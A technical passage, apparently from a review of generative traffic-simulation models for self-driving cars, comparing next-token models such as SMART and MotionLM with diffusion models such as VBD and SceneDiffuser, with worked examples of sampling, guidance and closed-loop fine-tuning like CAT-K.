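All these networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and they combine information through an operation called attention. For each token it updates, the network computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes two lists, a key and a value, for every token it may draw on. The more closely the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the network adds to its description of the token being updated. For example, if a car's query matches the key of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the pedestrian's movement affects the car's next token.

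*MotionLM* tested the effect of attention between agents by training one version with it and one without. Each version predicted the next eight seconds for pairs of agents that Waymo had labelled as interacting. Adding this attention reduced the rate at which the two agents' boxes overlapped from 0.040 to 0.029 per scene, a drop of a little over a quarter. In one scene, the version without it predicted that a turning car would hit a crossing cyclist, while the version with it predicted that the car would give way. The lower rate, about one scene in 34, is still far higher than the rate at which real drivers collide.

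A second experiment varied how often the agents could take account of each other, from only at the start to every half-second step. The table gives averages over eight separately trained networks. The minADE is the average distance in metres between the logged trajectory and the closest of six generated ones. A miss is a scene where none of the six comes close enough for both agents. Mean average precision (mAP) is higher when the model gives its highest probabilities to correct predictions.

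| Interval between updates | minADE, m | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s (start only) | 1.068 | 0.511 | 0.156 |
| 4 s | 1.063 | 0.509 | 0.155 |
| 2 s | 1.051 | 0.504 | 0.159 |
| 1 s | 1.042 | 0.501 | 0.164 |
| 0.5 s | 1.035 | 0.494 | 0.169 |

The improvement is steady but only 3 cm in minADE. Distance to the logged trajectory isn't very sensitive to interaction, because a car that just misses a cyclist can follow almost the same path as one that just hits them.

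*MotionLM* took first place in Waymo's challenge for interacting pairs in 2023, with an mAP of 0.218 against 0.205 for the previous leader, JFP. Its entry drew 512 rollouts from each of eight networks and grouped them into six joint outcomes, each with a probability. JFP generates each agent's trajectories separately and then scores how well they fit together. *MotionLM* also had a slightly lower miss rate (0.412 against 0.423), but its minADE was slightly worse (0.891 m against 0.882 m) and its overlap rate was almost the same (0.0261 against 0.0267). So next-token prediction helped mostly with assigning probabilities to outcomes and wasn't necessary for keeping the agents apart. In the challenge for single agents, *MotionLM* came second on the main measure and had the lowest miss rate.

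Much of this performance depends on drawing many rollouts. With one network, minADE fell from 1.98 m with one rollout per scene to 1.08 m with 32 and 1.03 m with 512. A forecaster can keep the best summary of hundreds of rollouts, but a simulator has to use each one, including the poor ones.

### How SMART represents a scene

*MotionLM* puts all its agents' tokens into one sequence and applies attention across all of it. Two agents over eight seconds produce only 32 tokens, but 128 agents would produce 2,048, which would require over four million comparisons in each attention layer. SMART instead splits the work into smaller parts.

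The program first cuts every lane and road line on the map into pieces of at most 5 m and matches each piece to one of 1,024 typical shapes, much as it matches movements to motion tokens. Each resulting road token also includes the piece's position, direction and type. A small network, RoadNet, then applies attention between nearby road tokens, so that the description of each piece reflects the shape of the road around it. During training, RoadNet also predicts which piece comes next along the road, a task Wu and colleagues added so that the network would learn how the pieces connect.

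A second network, MotionNet, processes the agents' movements. For each agent it applies attention three times in a row:

1. over time, to the agent's own earlier tokens;
2. to the map, using road tokens within 50 m;
3. to the neighbours, using the latest tokens of other agents within 50 m.

The standard version has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and repeats this sequence six times. After one pass, a car's description includes its neighbours' latest moves, and after two it can include what those neighbours were responding to. The split also reduces computation. With 128 agents and 16 steps, each token requires at most 144 comparisons with its own past and its neighbours, or about 295,000 in total, one-fourteenth of the number required if all the tokens were in a single sequence.

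When the network compares two tokens, it receives the distance and direction from one to the other and the difference in their headings, never their locations on a global map. A junction therefore gives the network the same input whichever way it faces. *MotionLM* instead encodes the scene again for each agent it predicts, centred on that agent, which would take a lot of computation for a whole street. Baniodeh and colleagues encode the scene once, centred on the self-driving car. Trajeglish also uses one shared frame but picks it at random during training, so its network has to learn from examples that the choice doesn't matter.

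Relative positions also let SMART reuse past computation. An agent's earlier tokens and the distances between them don't change when the agent adds a new one, so SMART stores its results for the past and computes only each agent's newest token at each step. If the scene had to be re-centred on each agent's new position, the stored results would be out of date after every move.

Wu and colleagues report 5 to 20 milliseconds per step, depending on how crowded the scene is, with an average below 10. Their comparison of model sizes gives slower averages, 17 milliseconds for the version with 7 million parameters and 47 for the largest, which has 101 million. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) also measured 17 milliseconds in *INTERACT*, a planner that uses SMART to predict the surrounding traffic. At 17 milliseconds per step, eight seconds of traffic take a little under 0.3 seconds to generate.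 The largest version would take about 0.75 seconds, so all of them run much faster than real time.

### From the scene to a new position

Suppose SMART is about to move a car that is 100 m east and 50 m north of a reference point, heading 30 degrees north of east at 10 m/s. The network applies its three kinds of attention and returns a raw score for each of the 1,024 vehicle tokens. To keep the example short, say there are only four tokens: going straight on (2.5), slowing gently (1.35), drifting left (1.0) and swerving right (−1.0). *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper about randomness in AI agents, uses these scores to illustrate sampling.

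The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.637, the car goes straight on, and if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, the car slows. A draw of 0.90 falls in the third interval, from 0.839 to 0.981, so the car drifts left.

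Say that token means 5 m forward, 0.3 m to the left and a turn of 3 degrees. The program rotates the movement to match the car's heading and adds it to the car's position:

east: 100 + 5 cos 30° − 0.3 sin 30° = 104.18 m

north: 50 + 5 sin 30° + 0.3 cos 30° = 52.76 m

The new heading is 33 degrees. The program also draws a token for every other agent in the same step. It then adds all the new tokens to the sequence, uses the new positions to find which agents and road pieces are within 50 m of each other, and starts the next step. If software under test controls one of the cars, the program enters the software's move instead of drawing a token for that car.

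### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The program can adjust the probabilities before it draws. The simplest adjustment is temperature, T, which divides every score z before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the network learned them. A lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens, and a higher one spreads the probability more evenly:

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
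|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.518 |
| Slow gently | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.241 |
| Drift left | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.191 |
| Swerve right | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.050 |

Two other methods remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, the car can only go straight (0.76) or slow down (0.24). Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, it keeps the first three tokens and drops the swerve. Top-p keeps only one token when that token has nearly all the probability, and many when the probability is spread out.

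The reason to remove unlikely tokens is that small probabilities of senseless moves add up over a rollout, as with label smoothing. But this can also rule out real swerves and emergency stops. Always taking the most likely token would be worse still, because every rollout of a scene would then be the same.

Wu and colleagues chose top-k with k = 5 for SMART as a compromise, and *MotionLM* uses top-p with p = 0.95. A k of 5 now looks too small, because when Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared settings on a SMART model in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, they got realism scores of 0.7545 with k = 5, 0.7654 with 32 and 0.7629 with 64. Raising k from 5 to 32 mainly improved the part of the score that covers speed and acceleration, which would make sense if the five most likely of the 1,024 tokens often represent nearly the same movement. Raising it further to 64 lowered the part that covers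 interactions between agents. The smallest k did best in the 2% of scenes that the model already handled best, while larger values did better in the 2% it handled worst.

This suggests adjusting k to the network's uncertainty, and the same paper proposes a formula that nominally keeps k between 16 and 80. Using this formula raised the score to 0.7670. However, the formula as printed never gives a k below 48, because it uses entropy to measure uncertainty, and entropy can't be negative. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of sampling narrowly in easy scenes, so it isn't clear what produced the gain.

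The best temperature also depends on how realism is measured. Trajeglish first got its best benchmark results at a temperature of 1.5, which made it produce unusual moves more often than its learned probabilities implied. Philion and colleagues suggest this helped because the score fell sharply if a model never produced what the real driver did, and much less if it got the frequencies wrong. In December 2023 Waymo corrected how the benchmark detects collisions and departures from the road. The best temperature was then 1.0, which scored 0.644 against 0.608 for 1.5.

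### Fixing one agent's path

A planner needs to know how other road users would respond to something its car hasn't done yet, such as merging into a gap. An autoregressive model can estimate this with a conditional rollout, which fixes one agent's path in advance and samples only the others. Distelzweig and colleagues do this with an ordinary SMART model and no retraining. They convert a proposed four-second plan into eight tokens. After each step, they replace the token SMART drew for the planner's car with the plan's next token, so the other agents respond to the plan as it unfolds.

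In one scene from *MotionLM*, when the model predicts a pedestrian's path alone, that path crosses the road. When the model is also given a fixed path for a car turning across the crossing, it predicts that the pedestrian will wait.

There are two ways to fix an agent's path, and they give different predictions for other agents. Let x₁ to x₁₆ be the fixed agent's tokens and yₜ another agent's token at step t. In a causal rollout, yₜ depends only on the fixed agent's past tokens, x₁ to xₜ₋₁. In an acausal rollout, yₜ depends on all 16 tokens, including future ones. *MotionLM* tested both on recorded pairs of agents, predicting one agent's path given the other's true path. Compared with predicting the agent alone, the causal version improved soft mAP (a more lenient form of mAP) by 3.7%, from 0.395 to 0.410, and the acausal version improved it by 8.2%, to 0.427.

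The acausal version is more accurate because the fixed agent's future contains clues about the other agent. Suppose a self-driving car has stopped behind another car. In nearly every recording where the car behind moves forward, the car in front has moved first. When the planner evaluates driving forward, an acausal model therefore treats that movement as evidence that the car in front has left, and predicts an empty road. The plan looks safe, but it would drive the car into the back of a stationary one.

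*MotionLM* shows the same error in a scene with two moving cars. When the program made the rear car brake to a stop, the acausal model predicted that the front car would stop too, as if responding to the car behind, while the causal model predicted that the front car would continue at a constant speed. When the program made the front car brake, both models correctly predicted that the rear car would stop.

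The acausal model estimates what one car was probably doing given that another car moved, which is useful for reconstructing a recording. A planner has to predict what the other car will do if its own car moves, and better accuracy on recorded pairs doesn't show that a model can do this. Simulating traffic requires the same kind of prediction. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that a model conditioned on another agent's future can react to it in advance, and that closed-loop simulators prevent this by replanning from what has actually happened. Reacting in advance is a particular concern for methods that generate all the steps together.

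Causal rollouts reduce the problem but don't remove it. Once the self-driving car has moved forward for half a second, that movement is part of the past, and the network may still treat it as a sign that the car in front is leaving. *MotionLM* doesn't claim that its network learns causes, because recordings alone can't reveal them when something outside the data, such as a police officer waving cars through, influences both drivers.

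Evidence that conditional rollouts improve planning is mixed. Distelzweig and colleagues compared their planner with a version in which SMART predicted the traffic without being given the car's plan. In 30 lane-change scenes, leaving out the plan lowered the score by 4.4 points out of 100, mostly because the car made less progress. In a larger set of difficult nuPlan scenes, leaving it out raised the score by only 0.1 points. This difference is plausible because changing lanes in dense traffic depends on another driver making room, whereas in many other difficult scenes the other drivers would do much the same whatever the self-driving car did. Thirty scenes are too few to say how large the benefit is.

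## Generating motion by diffusion

Unlike a next-token model, which never changes an earlier move, a diffusion model corrects the whole predicted future over several passes through the network.

### From noise to a path

To train the network, the program takes a recorded future x, such as the positions of two cars over eight seconds, and adds random noise ε to every number in it. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The program picks a new σ for each example, so some copies are slightly blurred and others are unrecognisable. The network D receives the noisy copy, the value of σ and the scene c (the map, the lights and the agents' past), and has to return the original. Jiang, Cornman and colleagues (2023), in *MotionDiffuser*, an early diffusion model for several road users, use the squared error as the loss:

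L = E ‖D(x + ε; c, σ) − x‖²

where E means the average over recordings, noise levels and noise.

Squared error is also what makes a regression network aim between the two roads at a T-junction. A diffusion model avoids this because it makes many estimates for each sample, and the noisy input gradually comes to favour one road. Suppose again that half the drivers end up 10 m to the left (+10) and half 10 m to the right (−10). If z is the noisy value, the estimate with the lowest average loss is

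D = 10 tanh(10z/σ²)

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. To generate a path, the program starts with a random z, computes D and moves z part of the way towards it. In the simplest version, a step that lowers the noise level from σ to σ′ is

z′ = D + (σ′/σ)(z − D)

In the run below, z starts at 8 m with σ at 20 m. The first three steps each halve the noise level, and the fourth removes the remaining noise.

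| Noise level σ, m | Noisy value z, m | Estimate D, m | Value after the step, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 2.5 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first the noise hides almost everything, so the best estimate is near the midpoint. By the third step, a value of 4.8 would be very unlikely if the driver had turned right, so the estimate jumps to nearly 10. A start at −8 would have ended at −10. Positive and negative starts are equally likely, so half the samples turn each way and none ends up in the middle.

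A real model denoises thousands of numbers at once. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces VBD, which denoises the actions of 64 agents together. Each agent has 40 actions, and each action is two numbers, making 5,120 numbers in all. VBD takes 50 denoising steps and adds a little fresh noise after each one, while MotionDiffuser takes 32 steps.

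VBD generates accelerations and turning rates, and a simple formula for motion converts them into a path. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained the network to recover the accelerations and turning rates directly, small errors built up over eight seconds and the generated cars didn't follow the road. The same network worked when the loss compared the resulting paths instead.

Using continuous numbers doesn't remove reconstruction error either. Converting recorded paths into VBD's actions and back shifted them by 22 cm on average, and by 51 cm after eight seconds. That is more than the few centimetres of error most tokenisers introduce, although training on the reconstructed paths lets the network compensate.

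### Two meanings of "token"

Diffusion researchers also use the word "token", but they usually mean a list of numbers that a transformer processes as one unit. Their models have no vocabulary, so they don't assign a probability to each possible next move.

In MotionDiffuser, one token holds an agent's whole future. The model compresses the 80 positions (160 numbers) into 10 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a dataset. Because road users move smoothly, the rebuilt paths are off by only 6 cm on average. Jiang, Cornman and colleagues found that the compression also made forecasts for pairs of interacting agents more accurate, lowering minADE from 1.03 m to 0.88 m.

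*SceneDiffuser* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2024) represents a scene as a table with a row for each agent and a column for each time step. Each cell holds the agent's position, heading, size and type. Some cells are known in advance, and the network fills in the others. It predicts the future when the known cells are every agent's past. It can also generate the rest of the traffic from the complete paths of some agents, which lets a user add a car to a recorded scene.

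Masked diffusion uses a finite vocabulary and corrupts a sequence by replacing tokens with a blank marker instead of adding noise to numbers. *Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes generating a sequence by starting with every position blank. The network gives a probability distribution for each position. The program samples from the distributions at some positions, keeps those tokens, blanks the rest again and repeats.

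*ReflectDrive-2* (2026) applies masked diffusion to a plan of eight waypoints. Each waypoint has one token for its forward position and one for its sideways position, so the plan has 16 tokens. A next-token model would need 16 passes to write it. With masked diffusion, the number of passes depends on the number of rounds the program uses, not the number of tokens, and the program can later blank and rewrite any token.

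Filling several blanks in the same round has the same weakness as letting several agents choose at once. Suppose the last two waypoints at a T-junction are both blank, and the network gives each a 0.5 probability of being on the left road. If the program samples both in one round, they land on different roads half the time. Using more rounds reduces the problem but takes longer. *ReflectDrive-2* also reduces it by choosing possible end points first and drafting a separate plan towards each. According to *WAM-Diff* (2025), the first attempts to use masked diffusion for driving did worse than the best next-token models. All three systems plan for one car, so their results are weak evidence of how well the method would handle a whole scene.

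### Keeping the agents consistent

The main argument for diffusion is that it refines the paths of all agents at all time steps together. Suppose that, early in denoising, the noisy paths of two cars both pass through a narrow gap in the fifth second. In the next pass, the network can slow one of the cars from the first second onwards. A next-token model has already fixed the first four seconds by the time the conflict appears.

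Coordinating the agents reduces collisions. In 500 Waymo scenes chosen for their interactions, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found a collision rate of 2.5% with diffusion, compared with 5.6% when selected agents followed their own most likely paths. MotionDiffuser's predictions for pairs of agents overlapped in 3.6% of scenes, compared with 6.1% for Wayformer, a forecaster with the same scene encoder but no diffusion.

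But next-token models also coordinate agents, and diffusion's advantage over them is less clear. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict six joint futures for each scene. The collision rate was 6.4% for VBD, a diffusion model, 5.0% for SMART, a next-token model, and 4.4% for the best version of *MDG*'s own diffusion-like model. The gap between the two diffusion models is larger than the gap between the better one and SMART. On Waymo's test of interacting pairs, MotionDiffuser's closest prediction was on average nearer to the true motion than *MotionLM*'s (minADE of 0.86 m against 0.89 m), but MotionDiffuser missed slightly more often and was worse at judging which of its predictions were likely (mAP of 0.20 against 0.22).

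Generating all time steps together also makes it easy for agents to react to events that haven't happened yet. Each MotionDiffuser token represents an agent's whole future, so the first second of one car's trajectory can depend on the last second of another's, as in *MotionLM*'s acausal rollouts.

VBD and *AutoWorld* (2026), which also generates all agents' motion jointly, prevent this with a causal mask that stops each time step from using information from later ones. However, the mask also stops a conflict in the fifth second from changing a move in the first. A simulator that has to react to a car it doesn't control can't let later steps change earlier ones, so part of the argument for diffusion applies only when the model controls every agent.

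### Steering a sample towards a goal

Someone testing a self-driving car may want another driver to run a stop sign, or a pedestrian to reach a certain corner. With a diffusion model, they can ask for this without retraining. They write a function J that is higher the better a path meets the request, such as minus the distance between the path's end and the chosen corner. After each denoising step, the program nudges the result in the direction that raises J:

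z′ (guided) = z′ + λσ ∇J(D(z))

Here λ sets the strength of the nudge, and ∇J is the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing z increases J fastest and the steepness of that increase. This method is called guidance. The program computes J from the network's clean estimate D, because a path that is still mostly noise has no meaningful end point or distance from other cars.

To get a right turn from the T-junction sample that started at 8 m and turned left, the user can set J = −½(D + 10)², which is highest when D is −10. In the first step, D is 2.0 and rises by 0.24 for each metre that z rises, so the gradient is −(2.0 + 10) × 0.24 = −2.9. With λ = 0.1 and σ = 20, the nudge is −5.8 m, which moves the result from 5.0 to −0.8. Even with no further nudges, the remaining steps carry it to −9.95 m, because the nudge came before the direction of the turn was settled.

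Pushing a finished path towards a goal works much less well than guidance. Jiang, Cornman and colleagues tried to make 64 samples per scene end where the real agents had ended. When the program adjusted the samples after generating them, they all reached the target, but along unrealistic routes, and the minADE rose to 4.56 m from 1.26 m with no target. With guidance, the minADE fell to 0.53 m, and 95% of the samples ended within 2 m of the target. A second function, which pushed agents apart when they came within 5 m of each other, cut overlaps from 5.9% to 0.8%.

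Similar guidance reduced VBD's collision rate from 2.5% to 1.1%, but the average distance from the recorded paths rose from 1.01 m to 1.11 m. In one scene, Huang, Zhang and colleagues guided a car through a stop sign, and an unguided car gave way to it.

A user can also steer a next-token model, for instance by fixing one agent's tokens. Giving the model a distant goal is harder, because its probabilities for the next half second don't show which token leads to a particular place eight seconds later.

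Guidance doesn't guarantee the result, though. When Huang, Zhou and colleagues assigned goals to agents in 1,000 scenes, guided VBD reached 44% of the goals, with a collision rate of 9.8%. Their own model reached 49%, with a collision rate of 5.4%.

SceneDiffuser uses a stricter method that corrects the estimate directly after every pass, for example by moving overlapping cars apart. Jiang, Bai and colleagues found that correcting only at the end removed the overlaps but left unrealistic layouts, while correcting after every pass let the network adjust the rest of the scene to fit. The correction has to be large, such as shifting a car's whole path, because the next pass tends to undo a change to only a few points.

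### Reacting to a car the model doesn't control

If a model controls every agent, it can generate eight seconds of traffic once and play it back. This fails when the software under test drives one of the cars. In *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation*, Liu, Niedoba and colleagues (2025) slowed one car so that it covered only half its recorded distance. The other cars didn't slow down for it when a joint diffusion model had generated their futures in advance, but they did when controlled by models that updated at every step.

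The obvious remedy is to generate a new future at every step and use only its beginning. SceneDiffuser needs 16 passes for one future, so replanning ten times a second for eight seconds takes 16 × 80 = 1,280 passes. Jiang, Bai and colleagues report that running VBD on the full Sim Agents test set originally required too much computation even at one plan per second. One 50-step plan takes VBD 1.48 seconds on a fast graphics card. The test set has 44,920 scenes with 32 rollouts each, so making eight plans per rollout, one at a time, would take one card about 200 days.

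Planning once a second saves computation but slows reactions. A following car may take almost a second to respond to the car ahead, and at 15 m/s it travels nearly 15 m in that time. With half-second tokens, the longest delay is half as long.

Frequent replanning can also make the simulated traffic less realistic. SceneDiffuser's realism score fell from 0.730 with a single plan to 0.492 with ten plans a second. Jiang, Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to inconsistency between successive plans. That can't be the whole explanation, because replanning would do no harm with a perfect model. The first step of a randomly drawn future has the same distribution as a randomly drawn next step. More probably, the drop is another case of covariate shift, in which the network makes small errors and replanning feeds them back into it 80 times.

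VBD gives some support for this reading. Its collision rate rose from 2.5% to 7.4% when the network received the past second of the agents' motion as well as their current states, as cars sped up or slowed down too much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues think the network was copying earlier motion instead of responding to the scene.

### Using fewer steps

The simplest way to save time is to take fewer, larger denoising steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues cut VBD from 50 steps to 5 with a faster sampling method and no retraining:

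| Denoising steps | Time per plan, s | Collision rate, % | Time with guidance, s | Collision rate with guidance, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 2.26 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 2.39 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 25 | 0.73 | 2.41 | 2.87 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 1.48 | 2.50 | 6.33 | 1.11 |

The extra denoising steps add variety but don't reduce collisions. The map and the agents' current speeds already determine much of what happens next, so the first estimate is often plausible. As the number of steps grew, the average sample moved further from the recording, but the closest of 32 samples came nearer to it. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) also found little benefit from many steps. Its model could use fewer steps when it started from proposed paths than when it relied on the scene alone.

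*MDG* can generate motion in a single denoising step. Its network learns from examples in which each agent and each time step has its own noise level, so at generation time it can denoise everything at once, forward through time, or one group of agents after another. As in the T-junction example, the best estimate at a high noise level lies close to the average of the possible futures, so one-step samples should be too similar to each other.

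The measurements fit this. With one step, samples were on average 2.76 m from the recording, and the closest of six was 1.95 m away. With five steps through time, the average rose to 3.12 m, but the closest sample was 1.84 m away. Twenty steps were worse on both measures, at 3.28 m and 2.05 m. Huang, Zhou and colleagues still chose one step for the Sim Agents benchmark, with a new plan every second. They came within 0.002 of the best realism score in their comparison, so a model can score that high even with limited variety.

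### Spreading the work over time

SceneDiffuser reduces the computation needed for replanning by keeping the old plan and refining it a little at every step. The near future is almost free of noise, the middle is half noise and the far end is pure noise. One pass through the network makes the whole plan slightly cleaner. The program then plays the first step, shifts the plan forward by a tenth of a second and adds a new step of pure noise at the far end. Each step is refined many times before it reaches the front, but the program needs only one pass per step because each pass refines the whole plan.

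Jiang, Bai and colleagues call this amortised diffusion. It takes 16 passes to create the first plan and then one pass per step, so eight seconds of driving takes 96 passes instead of 1,280. It also raised the realism score from 0.492 to 0.673, presumably because the cars now keep to their plans. They trained the network for this by using sloping noise levels half the time and a single noise level for the whole scene the other half.

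Liu and colleagues use the same idea with a two-second window. For a four-second scene, their model needs a quarter of the passes of a diffusion model that generates each step from scratch. Their model also stayed closer to the recorded traffic, which they attribute to its ability to look ahead.

The drawback is that the other cars react more slowly to the tested car, which the model doesn't control. When the tested car brakes unexpectedly, the other cars' next few steps are already nearly free of noise, and the network has learned to change such steps very little. Liu and colleagues accept that this may cause more collisions with the tested car, and they describe their method as a compromise between speed and reactivity.

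### Hybrids of the two approaches

Diffusion can also replace token sampling inside an autoregressive model. The model still generates motion in time order, but it denoises each new piece instead of choosing it from a vocabulary. The baseline in Liu and colleagues' experiments denoises one time step at a time. It reacts quickly, but it repeats the whole denoising process at every step and doesn't predict beyond the next one.

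*Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) generates two seconds of movement at a time, plays the first half second and then generates again. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from points along a straight line between a random sample x₀ and a recorded movement x₁. To generate a movement, the program starts at a random point and follows the predicted direction in 16 steps.

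Hwang and colleagues argue that a fixed vocabulary rounds off small differences in how people drive, while unrestricted continuous output allows impossible movements, such as a car sliding sideways. Flow-ERD therefore generates continuous movements but applies different rules to each type of agent. Pedestrians can step sideways, but for cars and cyclists it uses only forward movement and change in heading. Flow-ERD ranks first for realism on the Sim Agents test set.

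In the model's second training stage, Hwang and colleagues use a form of distillation to make its own rollouts more realistic. Distillation in diffusion work often means training a network to do in one or a few steps what another does in many, but the finished model still takes 16 steps per plan.

The next table gives the number of network passes each method needs for eight seconds of traffic, based on the settings its developers used.

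| Method | Passes per plan | Time between plans | Passes for eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (next-token) | 1 | 0.5 s | 16 |
| MDG, one step | 1 | 1 s | 8 |
| VBD, 5 steps | 5 | 1 s | 40 |
| VBD, 50 steps | 50 | 1 s | 400 |
| SceneDiffuser, amortised | 1, after 16 at the start | 0.1 s | 96 |
| SceneDiffuser, full replanning | 16 | 0.1 s | 1,280 |
| Flow-ERD | 16 | 0.5 s | 256 |

A diffusion pass does more work than a SMART pass because it processes a stretch of the future for every agent rather than one new token each. In timings by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, SMART averaged 254 milliseconds, MDG took 253 with one step and VBD took 282. So a one-step diffusion model is about as fast as a next-token model, but each further step adds time. With five steps, both diffusion models took more than a second.

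Guidance slows some models much more than others. It raised VBD's five-step running time from 1.2 to 9.1 seconds, because the program computes gradients through the network five times in each step. MDG's time rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 seconds. Its program moves the path towards the goal directly, adds a little noise and has the network clean up the result, which probably avoids most of that computation.

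## Training the model to stay on course in its own simulations

A traffic model trained only on recorded histories is subject to covariate shift in simulation, where its own mistakes lead it into states that are rare or absent in the recordings. These mistakes accumulate because the model is more likely to make another one in an unfamiliar state.

Suppose the model picks a token that leaves a car travelling at 15 m/s pointed one degree too far to the right. With no correction, the car will be 2.1 m off its line after eight seconds, which can put it in another lane or off the road. Human drivers correct such errors almost at once, so the recordings contain few cars that have drifted a metre for no reason, and the network is trained on few examples of bringing one back.

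If the model makes a mistake like this in 1% of its steps and always recovers by the next step, an agent spends an average of 0.16 of its 16 steps off course. If it never recovers, the average is 1.29 steps, eight times as many. The share of agents off course then rises from 1% after the first step to 15% after the last, so the damage appears mostly late in a rollout. Wu and colleagues list collisions and departures from the map as the typical results.

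*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) measured a collision rate of 5.67% and an off-road rate of 15.14% for a SMART model with ordinary training. In the paper's examples, a parked car pulls out into a passing one and a cyclist leaves the road. The paper doesn't give the same rates for the recorded traffic. Some real agents also leave the drivable area, so not all of the 15% is error.

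The classic remedy, DAgger, lets the model drive and asks an expert for the right action in every state it reaches. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that manual labelling limits how far this can scale. An early planner, ChauffeurNet, instead learned from recordings that its developers had altered by shifting the car off its path and adding a designed route back. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is hard to do for pedestrians and cyclists, and that designed recoveries may make behaviour less realistic. Most traffic models use the recording as the expert. Wherever the agent has ended up, the right token is the one that brings it closest to the real agent's next recorded position.

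### Adding noise to the training tokens

The cheapest way to create off-course states is to choose slightly wrong tokens when converting the recordings. Trajeglish does this by drawing each input token at random, with probabilities that fall with distance from the recorded state:

q(c) ∝ exp(−d(c)/σ)

Here d(c) is the corner distance in metres between the state that token c leads to and the recorded state, and σ is 0.008 in the benchmark model. If only two tokens were available, at 1 cm and 2 cm from the recorded state, the program would pick the nearer one 78% of the time. The program then matches the next token from the noisy position. The target, which the network has to predict, is always the token that comes closest to the recorded path, so the network learns to cancel the noise.

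SMART picks with equal probability from the few tokens nearest to the recorded state. According to Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, the target is also a noisy token. The network therefore learns to continue slightly wobbly trajectories and learns less precisely how to return to the recorded path.

Neither method gained much from noise. Philion and colleagues found that it slightly improved Trajeglish's rollouts when the model controlled every agent. They also note that noise makes the network's information about other agents less accurate, which can make the model less responsive to them. That would matter most when software under test controls one of the cars. In SMART, a model trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo scenes improved its interaction score from 0.696 to about 0.75 with noise, while the score of a model trained on Waymo data stayed close to 0.807.

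Zhang, Karkus and colleagues think the methods fail because the noise is unrelated to the mistakes the model tends to make. A random shift of a few centimetres produces many states the model would never reach and few that it does reach. One of their experiments supports this. They kept Trajeglish's five nearest tokens as candidates but drew from them according to the model's own probabilities, and the realism score rose from 0.7562 to 0.7596. But further ordinary training of the same model gave 0.7590, so even the improved noise hardly helped.

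### CAT-K: staying close to the recording

A more direct approach is to train the model on its own rollouts, but a rollout may differ from the recording and be just as reasonable. If the real driver turned left and the simulated one has turned right, training the model to choose the token that leads back towards the recorded path would teach it to drive across the junction.

CAT-K, short for "closest among top K", avoids this by steering the rollout. At each step, the program takes the K tokens the model finds likeliest and picks the one that brings the agent closest to its recorded next state. Let sₜ be the agent's simulated state at step t, gₜ its recorded state, and f(sₜ, c) the state that token c would lead to. The rollout token rₜ and the training target uₜ are

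rₜ = argmin d(f(sₜ, c), gₜ₊₁), where c is one of the K likeliest tokens

uₜ = argmin d(f(sₜ, c), gₜ₊₁), where c is any token in the vocabulary

and "argmin" means the c that makes the distance smallest. The agent moves with the rollout token, so sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, rₜ), but the loss uses the target:

L = −(1/NT) Σ ln p(uₜ | simulated history)

The sum runs over N agents and T steps. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, except that the history comes from the rollout and the target moves the agent back toward its recorded trajectory.

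Suppose a car drifts left as it begins a lane change. To keep the example short, all five tokens move it the same distance forward and differ only in how far they move it sideways: −0.6, −0.3, 0, +0.3 or +0.6 m, where plus is left. The recorded car is 0.3, 0.8 and 1.1 m to the left after one, two and three steps. K is 2.

| Step | Recorded position, m | Two likeliest tokens (probability) | Rollout token | Simulated position, m | Target (probability) | Loss |
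|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 (0.50), +0.3 (0.30) | +0.3 | 0.3 | +0.3 (0.30) | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 (0.45), +0.3 (0.30) | +0.3 | 0.6 | +0.6 (0.15) | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.1 | +0.3 (0.50), 0 (0.25) | +0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 (0.20) | 1.61 |

In the second step, +0.6 would bring the car closest to the recording, but it isn't among the two most likely tokens, so the simulated car falls 20 cm behind. In the third step, ordinary training would have used +0.3 as the target, because its car would already be at 0.9 m. The CAT-K car is only at 0.6 m, so its target is +0.6, and the model learns to catch up. The average loss over the three steps is 1.57.

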